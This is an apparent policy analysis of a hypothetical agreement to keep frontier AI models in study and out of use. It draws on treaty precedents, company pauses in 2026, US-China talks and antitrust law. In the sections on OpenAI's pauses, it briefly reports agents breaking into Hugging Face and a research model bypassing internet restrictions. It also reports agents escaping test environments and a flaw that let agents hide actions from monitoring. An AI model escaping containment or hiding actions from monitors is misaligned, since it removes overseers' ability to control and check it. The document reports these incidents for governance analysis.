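Safety research is an obvious thing for rivals to share. In Gan's model of the two countries, matched safety research extends how long the agreement can hold from 18.9 to 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes safer and breaking away less attractive. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology or merging projects would reduce enmity. In Gan's ideal case for the three laboratories, each publishes its discoveries immediately, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace they would choose together. Real laboratories publish late and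 keep some work private, and anything they publish also reaches outsiders.

Payments could bring in a party that would otherwise prefer to race. Suppose a leading country expects 7 if both deploy, because it would probably win, while its rival expects 1. The leader would refuse an agreement worth 6 to each side. If the rival gave it 2 per period, the leader would get 8 and the rival 4, and both would be better off than in a race. But the payment would make the rival more likely to cheat, because its threshold for keeping the agreement would rise from 0.44 to 0.67, the same as the leader's.

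Payments of money or chips in instalments would stop after a breach, but a party that had received a new training method could keep using it. The parties could offer outsiders the same instalments in return for joining. An outsider with a weak model might accept, since it would have little to deploy. One close to the frontier could expect to win nearly all the customers the parties had given up by staying out, so it would ask for much more.

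## How have treaties that permit research but ban use worked?

States have several times agreed to allow research on something while banning its use. Some of these agreements are decades old, so parties have had time to learn how much a research exemption lets them do. Results have differed considerably across whaling, chemical weapons, biological weapons and the editing of human embryos.

Two draft AI treaties already borrow from one of these cases, the Chemical Weapons Convention. Miotti took some of his principles from it and from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues modelled their special inspections and dispute procedure on it. The drafts mostly borrow its inspection methods, whereas a study-only developer would care more about its research exemption. The comparisons with whaling, biological weapons and embryo editing are inferences that do not come from either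 draft. Scher and colleagues also warn that a precedent shows only that states can carry out a plan and does not guarantee that the plan will work.

### Whaling

The International Whaling Commission, set up under a 1946 convention, voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling by setting catch limits at zero. Governments could exempt themselves from the moratorium by objecting in time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule*. Norway and Russia have kept their objections, so the moratorium does not bind them. Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988.

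The whaling convention has a very wide research exemption. Article VIII allows any government to license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers the government "thinks fit", and exempts that whaling from the rest of the treaty. Licence holders may also sell the meat. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) describes how Japan used the clause. Japan began a research programme called JARPA in the season after it decided to withdraw its objection to the moratorium on commercial whaling, and killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 it started a successor, JARPA II, with yearly targets of 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales and no end date.

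Governments that wanted to take whales for research issued their own permits. The Commission's Scientific Committee could comment on the permits beforehand but could not block them. The only real check came when Australia sued Japan in 2010. ASIL's *Australia v. Japan* reports that Japan argued that whaling under Article VIII fell entirely outside the convention, and that the Court had no power to judge the character of its permits. The Court held that a state's own view of its purpose could not settle whether its whaling was for research.

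The Court declined to define scientific research. Australia had proposed four criteria, including peer review and a rule against killing whales when other methods would do, but the Court thought these described good research rather than the meaning of the treaty's term. It accepted that JARPA II could broadly be called research. It decided the case on the words "for purposes of", asking whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It considered the scale of the killing, how Japan had chosen its sample sizes, whether the catch matched them, the time frame, the scientific output and cooperation with other researchers. Officials could have other motives, and selling the meat did not disqualify the programme. But Japan could not fund the research by killing more whales than the research needed.

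The Court found, by twelve votes to four, that JARPA II failed this test. Japan had roughly doubled the minke target although the new objectives overlapped heavily with the old ones, and the Court found no evidence that it had studied whether non-lethal methods would work. Japan then fell far short of its targets. It caught 103 minke whales in 2012–13, killed only 18 fin whales in seven seasons, and never killed a humpback. It kept the targets while saying that it could get meaningful results from the smaller catch. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither of them about the programme's objectives. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

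Japan ended JARPA II, but in 2015 it began a new Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. It also excluded disputes over living marine resources from the Court's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The judgment ended one programme and probably helped to end Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, but the case took 46 months, and JARPA II had been running for more than eight years by the time the Court ruled.

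### The Court's test in an AI laboratory

A non-deployment agreement could adopt the Court's test, because inspectors can apply it without establishing anyone's motives. A developer would file a plan stating its research question, the number of runs it needs and an end date. Inspectors would then compare the plan with what the developer did.

OpenAI's evaluation on about 4,000 mathematics problems, which produced the 722 manuscripts, shows how inspectors might question the size of a study. If the aim was to measure how often the model solves problems of that type, a random sample of 1,000 would give the rate to within about 3 percentage points, and 4,000 would give it to within about 1.5. Inspectors could reasonably ask why OpenAI needed the extra 3,000. OpenAI might answer that it wanted separate results for each field of mathematics, or that success was rare and a small sample would contain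 too few examples to study. An expert could assess either answer, but not a bare statement that the work was research.

One of the Court's factors would mislead inspectors of an AI agreement, though. The Court counted JARPA II's thin publication record against it, because real research programmes produce papers. Japan's papers were plainly distinct from its whale meat, but papers that a frontier model produces may themselves be the work that the agreement forbids. A long list of publications would therefore be consistent with either study or use.

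### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its parties to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. It allows toxic chemicals to be used for industry, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, according to the text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Its strictest rules apply to the chemicals listed in Schedule 1, such as sarin and mustard gas, which have few peaceful uses.

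The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a state to hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in the types and quantities those purposes justify. A state may never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. It must make the chemicals at a single small-scale facility, with some smaller exceptions.

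| Place of production | Limit | Permitted purposes | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single small-scale facility | The state's one-tonne total | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Declarations, inspections and instruments on site |
| One other facility | 10 kg a year | Protective | Declarations, inspections and instruments on site |
| Other approved facilities | 10 kg a year each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Declarations, inspections and instruments on site |
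| Laboratories | Under 100 g a year each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | None under these rules |

The annex also restricts the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the larger vessels together may hold no more than 500 litres, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. These limits allow the facility to supply a laboratory but make it poorly suited to producing weapons. A state must give 180 days' notice before changing the facility, and must declare each year what it made and what it plans to make.

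Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that the quantities are correct. At the smaller declared sites, they also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose and nobody has diverted the chemicals. Any party can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site elsewhere, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead requires the council to approve each inspection by consensus and allows at most 20 a year in any one country. Even the stronger rule may have done little, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

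In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, but some states have still broken the rules. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW found that Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after it joined the treaty. The investigators concluded that the sarin was most likely made with an ingredient from Syria's old weapons stockpile, so the treaty's research exemption doesn't seem to have been the weak point.

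The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals, can also become outdated. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Schedule 1 did not then list. The parties added these agents in 2019, and OPCW (2020) explained that the existing rules for declaring Schedule 1 chemicals and facilities would apply to them. The attack was already illegal, because the Convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The schedules mainly determine what states must declare and inspectors must examine. An AI agreement could work the same way, with a general ban on deployment and numerical thresholds that determine which models and sites inspectors visit. A developer that built a powerful model below the threshold would avoid inspections for a while, but would still break the agreement by deploying it.

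The quantity limits are harder to copy. Using sarin depletes the stock, and inspectors can weigh what remains. Running a model doesn't use it up, so a cap would have to limit how much the model runs, which would cause the same difficulties for research as caps on processed text. A single site would be easier to copy, because it matches Scher and Thiergart's proposal to keep weights in one or a few guarded data centres. However, the United States has several competing frontier developers, which would have to share a site unless the government approved one for each.

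### Biological weapons

The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited only the use of biological weapons, as UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* explains, so states could go on developing and storing them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Under Article I, quoted in UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, the parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes or toxins in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* stresses that the ban is not absolute, since a state may keep agents it can justify. Article I doesn't mention research and sets no numerical limits.

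The parties soon disagreed over who should interpret the ban on equipment for biological weapons. Switzerland pointed out that hardly any equipment is made solely for such weapons, and reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the ban covered. The United States objected that states should not claim that right unilaterally. The ICRC agrees that few weapons or means of delivery would meet the American criteria.

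The treaty has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents, and it expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but outsiders learned little about the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. By most accounts it had employed tens of thousands of people.

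The Biopreparat case should lower expectations of whistleblowers in AI laboratories. Many employees knew the organisation's real purpose, but the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years before a senior scientist there told a foreign government. Secrecy and fear of punishment were enough to keep a very large programme mostly hidden.

From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) tried to add inspections. The draft negotiated by the BWC Ad Hoc Group still contained rival definitions of a biological weapon, and delegations could not agree on whether definitions belonged in an article or an annex. The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its companies and defence laboratories. AI developers would probably make the same two objections to inspectors reading their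 logs.

### Editing human embryos

No worldwide treaty governs the editing of human embryos. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 forbids interventions that aim to change the genes of a person's descendants, but it binds only about 30 countries, not including Britain or China. Regulation is mostly national. In Britain, licensed scientists may edit embryos in a laboratory and keep them for up to 14 days, but nobody may implant an edited embryo. China's 2003 guidelines set similar rules.

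Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses each research project and inspects the laboratories. In 2016 it allowed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit embryos to study early development. China relied largely on the ethics committees of hospitals and universities, and its guidelines carried few penalties.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Two months later, investigators in Guangdong province reported that he had forged an ethics approval and evaded supervision. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

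Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's plans, but none stopped him or disclosed them. His work became public because a journalist noticed his entry in a clinical trial register and because he wanted recognition. A developer that secretly used a frontier model to improve its next one would have no reason to announce it.

It still helps that the forbidden act, implanting an edited embryo, is so distinct from research. Implantation requires a patient and a clinic, and success produces a child. Researchers can edit hundreds of embryos without coming close to implanting one by accident. An AI test can become useful work without any such step, as happened with OpenAI's manuscripts.

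### How AI differs

| Object of study | Can someone copy it? | What use brings | How visible use is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales | No | Meat, and some money for research | Ships at sea and meat on sale |
| Chemical weapons | No, someone has to make each batch | A weapon of limited value against a prepared army | Victims and chemical traces |
| Biological weapons | Yes, within days from a living sample | A weapon that is hard to control | Production is easy to hide, and an attack can look like a natural outbreak |
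| Edited embryos | No, though others can repeat the method | Recognition, and perhaps a medical benefit | A child, though only a genetic test reveals the edit |
| Frontier models | Yes, within minutes | Tens of billions of dollars a year, faster research and military advantages | Internal use leaves few outward signs |

Biological weapons resemble frontier models most closely, because people can copy both and work on them in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention defines its ban by purpose and provides for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union's violation of it is the largest known of the four treaties. With only one case, we cannot tell how much the wording, the lack of inspectors and the nature of the Soviet state each contributed.

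The gain from use may matter even more. Japan's government subsidised its whaling for decades and left an international convention so that it could continue, although few Japanese people ate whale meat. Governments and companies would presumably stretch a research exemption further for a much larger reward. Many armies, by contrast, accepted inspections for chemical weapons more easily because they had decided the weapons were not very useful, but frontier AI developers do not see AI that way.

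### Wording and policing a research exemption

An AI agreement should not let a party that wants the research exemption decide whether it qualifies. The whaling convention did that, and only the Court corrected it. Miotti's draft leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means of the parties' choice, which may give a determined party the same freedom. The Court would be a weak safeguard. It could hear Australia's complaint against Japan only because both countries had accepted its general jurisdiction, which neither the United States nor China now accepts. The agreement would need its own review body, whose rulings took effect without the consent of the party under review. That body would also have to rule quickly, since the leading AI model can change many times in the years the whaling case took.

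Numerical limits and restrictions on purpose work better together than separately. Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits because they prevent disputes over wording, and they cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But a party can stay under a limit and still do forbidden work. The chemical weapons rules therefore require a state to justify the amount it holds as well as keep it below a tonne. An AI agreement could likewise cap how much a laboratory runs its models overall and require it to justify the scale of each study.

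Researchers should also have no claim on the by-products. Whaling licence holders could sell the meat, which gave them a reason to catch more whales than the science required. A laboratory that could sell or privately use the solutions its model wrote during tests would have a similar reason to run more tests than it needed. Handing the solutions to a common pool would remove most of that incentive.

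The drafters of a non-deployment agreement would also have to plan for withdrawal. Japan left the whaling convention about six months after announcing its withdrawal, and still had to catch whales before it benefited. A state that left the agreement could deploy its trained models the same day. The agreement could require a departing state to delete them, but inspectors could not be sure that no copy remained.

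## How far have AI companies and governments gone towards such an agreement?

By early December 2026, no company or government had bound itself to keep frontier models out of use. Companies voluntarily held back several times during the year, but mostly by delaying releases or training runs. A rival that does this can still use its best finished model for its own research, the use that would put a study-only developer furthest behind. Only two steps limited such use, each for two weeks or less at a time.

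| Step | What it restrained | How long | Did rivals do the same? | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos | General sale | February to June | No joint commitment | Anyone could see it was not on general sale |
| OpenAI's August pause | Training aimed at new products | Two weeks | No | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and internal use with tools | 11 days | No, Anthropic released a model two days in | OpenAI |
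| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Open-ended | No | Anyone could see it was not on sale |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Start of training | At least six weeks, to January | No matching delay announced | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model to make later ones more capable | 14 days per model | No matching rule announced | Anthropic |
| White House accord | No particular release or use | No fixed term | Six companies signed | Auditors, on voluntary terms |
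| US–China understanding | Major military operations without a human involved | No fixed term | Both governments | Neither has said |

### Holding back a release

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of putting it on general sale. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is otherwise hostile to Anthropic, Amodei later wrote on X that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Holding it back probably did lose Anthropic revenue, because customers pay for a model that no competitor can match. But limiting customers' access did not by itself stop Anthropic's own engineers from using the model, and Claude was writing most of the company's code in May, while Mythos was being held back.

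In September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up an upgrade but kept its existing business, since the earlier GPT-6 Astra still shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October.

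Unreleased models also kept producing results that mattered outside the companies. OpenAI published its 722 mathematics manuscripts about a week after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

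Ya Libnan also reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic staff think their companies' strongest models have become too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. If the companies respond only by withholding releases, they will be using their strongest models where outsiders cannot see them. That would be bad for a study-only developer, and arguably worse for public safety than it looks.

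### Pausing training and internal use

OpenAI first paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also moving resources into safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that for two weeks the company stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

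The second pause went further. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and any running of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October.

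For those 11 days OpenAI came close to non-deployment inside its laboratory, but it also stopped much of the study that a non-deployment agreement would protect. The pause applied to models with tools, so researchers could presumably still have inspected a model without them. An agreement could likewise restrict only the use of models with tools. That would be easier to police than a rule based on why a model is used, but it would interrupt research on how agents behave and would let officials keep asking a model for advice.

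OpenAI restarted after blocking internet access from its research environments and having teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from some environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI says it then fixed the weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement as "an offline world".

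Outsiders have confirmed little of this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An inspector relying on a developer's logs could also miss hidden actions, because a log can be incomplete even when the developer is honest.

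No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

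Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows the original start date and will know the new one. It still accepts that the date moved, because Anthropic had told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law therefore gave outsiders some assurance, but only about a decision that Anthropic chose to disclose. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from 9 November. It held back general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

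Anthropic's waiting period is closer to what a study-only developer would want from its rivals. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work may continue. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor and says it would give people time to study a new model before using it to help build the next one.

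The length of the wait makes a large difference. If a company finishes a new frontier model every ten weeks, a 14-day wait leaves its researchers 56 of the 70 days to use the newest model before the next one arrives. A 60-day wait leaves them ten days. With a 90-day wait, they can never use the newest model to build its immediate successor, so their AI research is always at least one generation behind.

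A 90-day rule would therefore remove part of the research advantage that rivals have over a study-only developer. But it would not limit sales, and it would depend on separating safety research from capability research. Anthropic currently makes that distinction itself, and AI agents that do interpretability work would be hard to classify.

### Why Anthropic would not promise to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, once included a broader pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped the pledge in February. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

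In June, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the public deliberation that is missing, and that a slowdown which let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said this would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms and be able to check one another, and someone to decide what starts and ends the pause.

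The argument assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that overtake it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Felstead (2026) observes that every laboratory may believe this about itself, so they all keep going. He cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. The more recent petition by AI company employees asks for an international framework, which at least addresses Anthropic's objection about rivals.

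Tech Trenches calls the June offer a pledge "that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. That seems too harsh given the November delay, which Anthropic made without waiting for anyone else. But a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would keep the larger promise.

Amodei widened the appeal on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes his proposal as three escalating steps: placing independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then coordinating within the industry, then coordinating between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. Altman also promised that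 OpenAI would match the commitment to embedded evaluators, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

These evaluators could eventually do some of an inspector's work, if they are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* doubts that they are, and reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An auditor with a contract of that size has a reason to stay on good terms with its client. A non-deployment agreement would probably need a body that the parties fund jointly and no single developer can dismiss.

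By 30 November the companies were calling for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for it, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators and the waiting period. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which developers would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

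None of these proposals would keep frontier models out of use for good. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would have the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

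In Lifland's plan, a pause by one country is a way to start an agreement. That could work if both countries feared the danger enough to be in an assurance game. If China's leaders valued the lead more than they feared the danger, they would use the pause to catch up.

### What governments did

On 29 September the White House got Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to sign a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is not enforceable in court and does not require a company to withhold or stop using any model. Two months later Ya Libnan reported "no new laws, no real enforcement".

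The agreement between the United States and China is also limited. At a summit in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly the same, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China writes "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether a stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion would count as one, and who would respond on each side.

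The next exchange was due by November, and the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

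VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

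The understanding also assumes that armed forces will use AI. A general who asks a frontier model for a plan and then approves it would comply, but a non-deployment agreement would have to forbid the general from asking. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

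Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump then told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on reasonable rules, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The incident channel might still help a later agreement, since a party accused of a breach would need a quick way to explain itself.

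### May competing companies agree not to deploy?

Companies that wanted to act without their governments would have a legal problem in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification, including output restrictions, in which competitors agree to limit what they make or sell.

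Felstead argues that a coordinated pause looks like an output restriction, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A non-deployment agreement between companies would probably look even more like one, because they would be promising each other not to sell finished models that customers wanted to buy.

Safety may not be a good defence, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that competing on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI companies would be making much the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not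 customers, but he doesn't expect a company's lawyers to rely on that.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes two situations in which courts may decline to apply the per se rule. One is that judges lack experience with the type of arrangement, which would help an AI agreement because nobody has tried one. The other is that the product could not exist without cooperation, as when sports teams have to agree on the rules of the game. That would help less, since AI companies already sell their products without any agreement.

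The risk also depends on how companies design the arrangement. Felstead applies the law to four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. The antitrust risk is low, because the companies have not agreed on anything.
- The companies sign a contract to pause together. The risk of per se condemnation is considerable.
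- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one company's model fails. This is easier to defend, particularly if the tests are objective, but one company's failure still holds back another's products.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for defection, are also evidence that an agreement exists. A company that agrees to inspections to make its promise believable could therefore increase its legal risk.

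On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown, possibly harming paying subscribers. The case may fail, because public statements of support fall far short of a contract. But a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

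### Who would change the law, and how

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that large companies want protection from smaller rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

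Officials are more open to narrower cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". He alluded to a 2014 statement by the two federal agencies that reassured companies sharing technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this approach does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a non-deployment agreement would cover.

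Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies and wants a narrow one with conditions against ordinary collusion. In 2025 he suggested that Congress could create protections modelled on existing laws about information sharing and joint research. One such law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, ensures that courts judge standard-setting bodies under the rule of reason, and he says an auditor serving several laboratories might qualify for this treatment. Holland & Knight warn that existing laws of this kind only partly protect pacing agreements.

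He also wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to reissue their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies have opened a public inquiry into that guidance. New guidance would reduce the risk of a federal case, but it would not stop private plaintiffs or the states from suing.

A statute would give much firmer protection. If Congress required companies to withhold models above a certain capability, each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its competitors. It would also bind companies that do not want to hold back, which is Amodei's reason for wanting a law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

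A non-deployment law would still face the objection that it protects incumbents. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. A non-deployment law would affect competition differently, because the largest companies would lose the most growth. But if existing models stayed on sale, newcomers could never offer anything better than those companies already had. Congress might have to control prices or require the incumbents to license their older models to others.

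An American law also could not bind a laboratory in China. To cover both countries, the two governments would have to agree on a rule and each impose it on its own companies. Antitrust law would then no longer be an obstacle, so it is a stronger objection to a pact among companies than to a treaty.

### Restraint without a promise

In 2026, Anthropic delayed Mythos and then a training run, and at least the second delay did not follow an incident. This contradicts the strongest version of the race argument, in which no company gives up anything until its rivals do. But companies held back releases for months and internal use for only days. Their incentives would roughly predict this, since internal use speeds up research and outsiders cannot see it. There are too few cases to be confident of the pattern, and OpenAI's two pauses may have lasted only as long as the repairs took.

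Amodei believes that restraint can spread by example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds this plausible but objects that Anthropic's progress also pushes others to race towards superintelligence. OpenAI's promise about evaluators fits Amodei's account, but American companies' continued launches of new models throughout the autumn do not.

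Those launches don't show that a binding agreement would fail, because no company had promised to hold back or would have faced a penalty for going ahead. The companies' support for regulation is also weak evidence that they would accept non-deployment, since most of what they proposed would let them sell a model once it had passed its tests. No company has yet had to keep a finished, profitable model with no apparent fault off the market only because it had promised its rivals to do so.

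## Which joint research institutions have been proposed, and would any only study models?

Competing companies find it hard to hold back together, so several authors have suggested that governments jointly run one advanced AI laboratory. If the strongest models existed only there, no rival would have its own copy to deploy, and the member states could watch each other study the shared models. This would suit a study-only strategy well, but most advocates of a joint laboratory want it for other reasons and expect people to use the models eventually.

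### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

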